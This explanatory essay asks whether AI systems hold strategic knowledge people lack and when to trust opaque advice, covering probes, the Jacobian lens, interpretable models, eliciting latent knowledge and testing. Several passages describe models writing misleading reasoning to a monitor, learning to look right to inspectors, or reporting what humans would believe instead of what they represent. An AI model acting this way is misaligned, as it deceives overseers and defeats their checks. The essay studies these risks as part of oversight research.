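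The probes were less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. In one version of the repeated game, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the probe had to identify the actual one. When the types differed only in how often they played A, accuracy was above 75 per cent for the larger models. It fell below 65 per cent when each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to work out the strategies, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the information was probably missing from the model's representations rather than just hard for a linear probe to read.

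### From observations to beliefs to actions

Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They use "belief" narrowly, to mean an estimate of a hidden fact that a probe can read when the model makes a choice. The term doesn't imply that the model is aware of the estimate or uses it.

They found that these beliefs got worse at following the evidence as a game went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent, each A should change the odds by the rule

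new odds of the second type = old odds × 0.63/0.28 = old odds × 2.25.

A single A should raise the probability of the second type from 50 to 69 per cent. The researchers measured how closely the actual changes followed this rule. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated game and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's changes in the repeated game were about the right size at first but later became too small.

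The opponent's first and latest choices were also easier to decode from Llama's activations than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a negotiation and cheating in between. This is plausible, but a choice that is harder to decode might still affect what the model does, so someone would have to test the strategy.

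The models also made poor use of the beliefs they had. Given a probability b(a′) for each choice a′ the opponent might make, the best reply is the action a that maximises

Σ b(a′) u(a, a′),

where u is the number of points the player receives. Suppose that A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time, A earns 4.8 points on average and B earns 3.6, so the player should choose A.

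Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's play closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and perfect choices. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap, bringing the total to about 97.5 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the models played badly with the information they had, but not that they hold knowledge beyond ours. The estimate concerns the opponent's strategy, which the simple predictor recovered almost as well. A person could count the opponent's choices, do the same short calculation by hand and easily outplay Llama.

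Part of the problem was that Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. This bias persisted when the researchers listed B first. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt made Llama's choices more balanced, but did not reliably raise the models' scores.

### Information that a model does not act on

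A model's activations can contain information that a probe can read but that has little effect on the action the model selects. AlphaZero's network may represent the mix of pieces on each side this way.

To test whether the models used their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues changed those beliefs by adding the probe's direction to the activations, so that a model would represent, for example, an opponent with a stronger card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the opponent really had such a card. In the repeated game, they did so in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50 per cent.

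The weak effect could also mean that the researchers changed the wrong thing. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this kind of intervention on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. It worked less reliably when the examples used to find the direction gave inconsistent results. Braun concludes that a single direction is sometimes a poor approximation of what the model represents. A model's representation of its opponent might therefore be more complicated than a single direction, and the probe might capture only part of it.

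Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that an accurate estimate was still available and the model failed to use it. Their comparison of scores supports this reply because it doesn't depend on any intervention. The cause matters for anyone who wants to improve the model, but in either case its activations contained enough information for better play.

A model can also play well when the probe finds little. In another test, where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94 per cent of the time in the hardest condition, where the type was least readable. It may have responded directly to the payoffs and past choices without first working out the type. Researchers looking for strategic concepts therefore can't rely on play or probe results alone, because a mediocre player may still contain useful information and a good one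 may not represent the concept that people would use to explain its choices.

The original tests required an immediate one-letter answer. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first. These models reported more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for a letter, although their beliefs still matched the evidence less well over time. The researchers could not run probes on these models because only the companies can inspect the activations.

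GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning. The best reply to its own stated belief would have improved on its play in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions to choose from, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. The model dates from March 2026 and was the newest in the study, so current systems may do better.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

For the probes in these games, the researchers had to choose in advance which facts to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't require this, called the Jacobian lens. It shows which words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

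For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is that layer's activations at one point in a text and h_final is the last layer's activations at the same or a later point. They average over 1,000 texts, so J captures what a change in h usually does and not its effect in one particular sentence. Multiplying the current activations by J and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words.

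For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

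These directions seem to affect the model's answers more than their size suggests. The researchers made a separate representation of each unspoken concept and split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it as expected in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the first part fixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this small set of representations to the brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

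This could help explain why the models in the strategic games made little use of their beliefs. Perhaps the probes' directions lay mostly in the part the lens can't express. Researchers could split those directions in the same way and test which part changes the models' choices. If only the expressible part changes them, the estimates may have been in a form the models could not use flexibly.

The lens can also show strategic thinking that a model's output leaves out. In behavioral tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readout when the output didn't state them. This is useful for monitoring a model, but people have long understood both concepts.

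### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction for each token, a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it is least able to show concepts that have no name. Even "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate tokens. An unfamiliar strategic concept might appear as scattered, loosely related words, or not at all.

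A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. The lens might show "sacrifice", "pawn" and "attack" for a chess position, but a reader couldn't tell from those words whether the sacrifice opens an attack or stops one. Much of what is new in a strategy may be in how its ideas are related, as in the grandmaster study, where the individual ideas in AlphaZero's plans were familiar.

At any point in a text, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so it isn't a store of hidden insights, but it also supports skills that the model uses without putting them into words. In one experiment, a model broke lines of text at about the right width, although no number appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of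 a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke lines.

A strategic skill could work the same way. If reinforcement learning turned a negotiating tactic into a habit, the model might use it without representing it in words, much as strong chess players choose moves they can't explain. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about harmful behaviour that training has made habitual.

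They also report that the lens sometimes produces lists they can't interpret. These may be noise, but some may come from concepts with no single-word name. Researchers could collect cases where such a list appears just before a model makes an unusually good decision, then check whether the same activations improve its decisions elsewhere.

### Giving a machine's concept a name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose using new words to communicate concepts that people and machines don't share. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that encode it. They made one word for a constraint on the length of an answer, another for variety among answers, and a third for the model's own standard of a good answer. The third word was meant to let people ask for answers that met this standard and study the results.

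A useful word has to name a concept that is neither too broad nor too detailed. The statement that AlphaZero will sacrifice material for a better position is true but too vague to guide a move. Nobody could use an exact list of every calculation in its network. The learner also has to be able to understand the concept, which is one reason to teach AlphaZero's ideas to world champions first.

People can use a new word without understanding it, so *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks the model what its new words mean. In one test, the researchers trained a new word on incorrect answers, starting from the numbers that represent the ordinary word "single". They then asked the model questions such as what kinds of responses the new word describes. A second language model's summary of the replies correctly described the habit of giving wrong answers. For some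 words, some of the questions did not produce a useful description.

New words can also work in combination. The same paper combined new words for three properties of an answer ("short", "numerical" and "likely"). These words produced the requested combinations more often than examples in the prompt did, particularly when the combinations included "likely".

The wrong-answer test was good because the researchers knew what the word should mean. They would have no such answer for an unfamiliar strategic concept. They could train a word on decisions in which a model did better than experts, ask for a description, and give only the description to another model. If the second model then made better decisions on new cases, the description would probably contain something useful, but it might be familiar advice, such as to gather more information before making an offer.

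### Models as teachers

A model could also teach through conversation, as Been Kim and others propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). The model would track what a person knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the person understand it. For instance, if someone had never heard of gravitational waves, the model might explain them before relying on the concept.

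The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts couldn't ask why it had rejected their moves. A language model would have an advantage over a fixed set of puzzles because it could answer that question, invent a simpler position and notice when a player had drawn the wrong lesson.

But a model can explain only what it can put into words, and its explanation may not match what drives its decisions. In the strategic games, the models' answers were usually less accurate than the probes. A fluent model could therefore teach people a sensible rule that has little to do with its own success. The same doubt applies to the written reasoning a model gives with its advice.

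### What a verified case would require

None of these experiments found a new strategic concept in a language model. Sobotka and colleagues looked for quantities that game theorists already use, the lens labels concepts with existing words, and the word for wrong answers stood for behaviour that people had chosen. Language models may still have strategic concepts that people lack, but nobody has confirmed an example.

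Forecasting would be a practical place to look for strategic knowledge that people lack, because the answers eventually become known. Researchers could start with a model that predicts better than the best human forecasters, and use only questions about events after its training so that it couldn't have read the answers. They could then look for a direction in its activations that is active when the model disagrees with those forecasters and turns out to be right. If changing the activations along that direction changed the forecasts, the model would probably be using it.

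Researchers would then need to describe the idea to specialists and ask whether they recognised it. Finally, the researchers could teach it to a random half of a group of experienced forecasters, give the other half an equally long lesson in ordinary forecasting methods, and compare the two halves' scores on new questions.

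## Relying on advice whose basis nobody can inspect

A model can give good advice long before researchers work out the idea behind it, and someone may have to decide whether to follow that advice before they do. Suppose a system has advised a hospital on 1,000 patients and done better than the hospital's doctors. It now recommends stopping a drug that every specialist would continue, and nobody can explain why. The system may have picked up something the specialists missed, or it may be making a mistake that hasn't come up before.

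### The case for trusting the record

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding how it relieves pain, and they are still not certain why lithium steadies moods. Evidence that these drugs worked was enough to justify using them. Plausible explanations have sometimes supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false.

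Rejecting a more accurate system can also do harm. If an opaque test finds 90 of 100 cancers and one that doctors can inspect finds 85, a hospital that insists on the second test misses five more cancers. The doctors' own judgement may be a poor alternative. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods.

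However, a network's good average record supports one surprising recommendation less strongly than a trial supports a drug. Patients respond differently to lithium, but every tablet contains the same substance, so a trial tests what the next patient will take. A network gives each patient different advice, and its record may not include anyone like the next patient.

An accurate system helps patients only if doctors act on its findings. If an opaque system finds ten cancers that doctors would have missed, but the doctors dismiss six of them because they can't see the reason for the finding, four patients benefit. A less accurate system that finds six and convinces the doctors every time helps six patients.

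### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that makes it keeps the formula secret. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

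CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

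However, COMPAS is a poor proxy for a neural network. As Rudin points out, experts designed it from surveys, and people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts gain nothing from its secrecy, but it doesn't show that three rules could replace a neural network that analyzes X-rays.

Broader comparisons suggest that readable models are often slightly less accurate than opaque ones, and sometimes just as accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only somewhat more accurate, and a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, and reports that it matched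 or beat opaque models on two datasets but fell behind one of them on two others. Readable models may instead need more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

These results mostly concern tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin says the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is usually a myth for such data. Readability can even improve accuracy when the records are messy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, while reading the results and correcting the data brought significant gains. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, still treats the trade-off as the general rule and says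 that simple models do worst on complex tasks. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different tasks in mind.

A readable model may also be unable to represent what makes an opaque one interesting. A concept bottleneck model scores each input for concepts that experts have chosen, then predicts from those scores alone. Parisini and colleagues explain that such a model loses accuracy when the task depends on a concept missing from the experts' list. Developers can let other information bypass the list, but then people can no longer see everything the prediction is based on.

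Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to use, a skilled researcher may be able to build a readable model that finds it too. This is plausible when the pattern is a new combination of familiar variables, but much less so in Go, where nobody has a readable program as strong as KataGo. Rudin has also proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how well readable models do on the same task. That seems sensible whichever side is right, because a hospital would then know how much accuracy it gained by using the opaque model.

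### How a good record can mislead

A system's track record covers only the conditions under which people collected it. KataGo's record was superb until an opponent beat it by surrounding a ring of its stones, and a network that relies on a shortcut to read X-rays can fail when the hospital buys a new machine. According to Rudin, Google used a commercial model during the 2018 California wildfires that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The unusual smoke is an obvious possible cause of the error, but outsiders can't check because the model is secret.

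The record may also measure success at something other than what people want. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This matched the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

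People who want readable models see the asthma rule as a reason to inspect models, since anyone who reads the rule will be suspicious. Others reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a decision it was never tested on. Both are right, but the second argument depends on someone noticing that the decision is different. Doctors can easily notice this with asthma, which they all understand, but it is much harder with a pattern none of them knows.

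### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the law that produced its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

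They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

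In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't include distance. As a check, they applied the program to predictions from a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, and it found Newton's law in all five samples. So the procedure works, although the network had a harder task than the simple method because it had to infer the masses and velocities from a list of positions.

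The force test depends on one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on a planet's position, velocity and mass, trained a copy of the network on each, and looked at how the copies filled in the missing answers. A network that uses Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state. This network often gave different answers for such planets, and gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

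Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had learned as much about the board as the task required. A network that does poorly on this test may still have learned something it can use elsewhere. When a transformer that had learned to predict moves was then trained to identify which player had more pieces, it reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

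Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems per model, and newer models might well do better.

The failure on orbits was partly due to the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated code. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Without a good representation of space, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

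Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. Two positions are therefore enough for someone who knows the law. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

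| Past positions available | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |

A network given a long history of a planet's positions apparently fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given a short history calculates something like Newton's force. Anyone choosing between them by past accuracy would pick the one that fits an ellipse. But if a collision changed the planet's speed, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, while the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

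Their result is also narrower than the title suggests. The probes show that the force is present in the activations, but they don't show that the network uses it. Every sun in their simulation had the same gravitational pull, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, which nobody could work out from just two positions of a planet. The researchers also knew which law to look for, but someone relying on a model of the economy or of a disease has no established law to compare it with.

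### Explanations that don't help

Most explanations of opaque models come from a separate, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. The simpler model may also make the same predictions on a different basis. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through its correlations with age and criminal history. A defendant may have good grounds for complaint in either case, but the grounds would differ.

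An explanation can also be too vague to expose a mistake. Rudin shows two heat maps of a network's evidence from the same photograph of a husky, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might be reassured that the network was looking at the dog.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can give doctors a working understanding of a system and make them more accurate when they use it. That may be true on average, but an explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the system's advice will also raise their scores whenever the system is right. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the system is wrong.

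People often accept advice too readily already. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right less than half the time when it was wrong. This is compatible with London's point that professionals trust themselves too much, because the same doctor can dismiss good statistical advice in one case and accept a bad suggestion in another. Simply telling people to trust a system more, or less, therefore won't fix the problem.

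Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another kind of explanation. A person or a second model can monitor this text and step in if a plan rests on a false assumption or on deceiving someone. That works only if the text reflects what produces the answer. A model could do the important reasoning in its activations and write down something more conventional. One test is to change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the conclusion probably didn't depend much on that step.

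Training can make the problem worse. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post, Evan Hubinger quotes Olah, an interpretability researcher, and his co-authors. They suggest that people could give a model feedback on how it reaches decisions as well as on the decisions themselves, but warn that this might teach the model to look right to the people inspecting it. Similarly, if developers penalise every suspicious sentence in a model's written reasoning, the model may stop writing such sentences without changing what it does.

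### Learning from the model instead of obeying it

Olah's more ambitious idea, which he calls microscope AI, is to avoid taking advice from the model at all. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and leave the decisions to people. Olah illustrates the difference with Google Translate, which gives users a translation. A microscope would give them access to everything the system had implicitly learned about the languages.

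This approach is meant to be safer. A system that takes actions, or learns to give advice people will like, may come to influence people in ways nobody intended. A model that only predicts data is less likely to develop such habits, and it can't act on them if people use only what they have understood and checked. The search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero and the analysis of Pleiades for signs of Alzheimer's were modest examples of this approach.

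Learning from a model in this way is slow, however. The chess researchers had to extract, filter and teach each concept before a grandmaster could use it, while AlphaZero can just play the move. Much of what the model has learned is also lost. In the mug-shot study, the features that people could name explained only a small part of the network's predictions. A company that studied its model would usually fall behind a rival that let a similar model act, and Olah himself agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive. Hubinger suggests they might still be practical for a while if the leading developers had a large head start and very good tools.

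The knowledge behind the advice may also be too extensive for any one person to understand. Olah thinks researchers could in principle turn a network into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the code of the Linux operating system. Programmers understand Linux, but each of them knows only a part of it. Partial knowledge is enough to repair one component, but it is much less useful if a decision depends on thousands of parts at once. Some discoveries can be stated briefly, such as the slope of a knot, which is a single ratio, but a poker strategy in which every situation has its own frequencies can't be.

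Olah also expects networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks approach human ability, and then more alien as they go beyond it. If so, a microscope would work best when people had least to learn from it. Hubinger is more optimistic and suggests that people could use other AI systems to help interpret the alien concepts, though they would then have to trust those systems.

### Asking the model what it knows

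In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why it is hard to get an AI system to report the information it has, and named the problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching see nothing wrong, but the system may represent the theft in its activations, because it tracked the events that led up to the picture.

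Researchers could train a second model, called a reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", rewarding it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth. The reporter might learn to translate what the system represents, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter would give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so the training can't distinguish them. They differ only when the camera has fooled people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

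One possible remedy is to favour the simplest reporter, in the hope that translating the system is simpler than imitating a person. But translation gets harder as the system becomes more complex, while people stay as easy to imitate as before. In the hospital, a reporter might give a risk to the kidneys as the system's reason for advising that the drug be stopped, simply because a doctor would find that reason the most convincing.

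Researchers can test proposed solutions by hiding a fact from the people who train the reporter and checking whether the reporter's answers reveal it. Success would be encouraging, but the method could still fail on facts that nobody knows.

### Checks that don't require looking inside

A trial can test a system without anyone understanding it. Researchers randomly choose which doctors see its advice and compare how their patients do. This also captures what doctors do with the advice, including when they ignore it or follow it too readily. But a trial is poor at detecting rare disasters. If a system fails badly in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no such failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a useful rule:

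largest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n.

Even if the hospital's system had never failed badly in its 1,000 cases, its true rate of serious failures could still be as high as three in every 1,000 patients. All of this assumes that future patients resemble past ones.

Staged use protects better against changing conditions. The hospital could first run the system without acting on its recommendations and compare them with what happened, then use it where mistakes are easy to reverse, and extend it only if the results remain good. The hospital has to decide in advance which results would make it stop, because people may be tempted to explain away the first bad ones. If harm takes years to appear, the hospital may reach the last stage before detecting it.

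Adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for failures, uncovered a weakness in KataGo that ordinary users had missed for years, so it is probably the best way to find rare mistakes before they do damage. Finding no mistakes is less informative, since new attacks kept beating the repaired versions of KataGo. The testers must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. Any amateur Go player can see that a ring of stones is dying, but perhaps nobody can tell whether an unexplained medical recommendation is a mistake.

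A second model can provide a check in such cases if its errors are independent. Two models that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time would then both be wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. But models trained on similar data in similar ways tend to share mistakes, as KataGo and Leela Zero do. At worst, they make exactly the same mistakes and the second model adds nothing. The best check therefore comes from a model that uses different data and a different method, and a readable one would be particularly valuable. Disagreement between the models is a good reason to pause, but agreement is only mildly reassuring.

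Some decisions come up only once, such as whether to dam a river or how to respond to a particular military threat. Let G be what people gain by following good advice instead of their usual judgement, and L what they lose if the advice is bad. If the advice is good with probability p, following it pays on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L/(G + L).

When the possible loss is 999 times the gain, p has to be above 0.999. By the rule above, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 comparable cases without a failure, and no government has faced that many crises of this kind.

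Trials are of little use for such a decision, except as evidence of the system's general ability. Adversarial tests and independent models are more useful because people can apply them to the recommendation itself before acting. They can change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the advice changes, or use a differently trained model to look for the plan's weakest point. Staging helps if the decision can be split up. If a plan depends on how a rival will respond to a small concession, a government can offer it and wait for the response before committing to the rest.

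If the plan can't be split up and the possible loss is enormous, a good record alone doesn't justify following advice that nobody can support on other grounds. This changes when refusing the advice is just as dangerous. For a patient who will probably die under the usual treatment, L may be no larger than G, so the advice needs only a better than even chance of being right.
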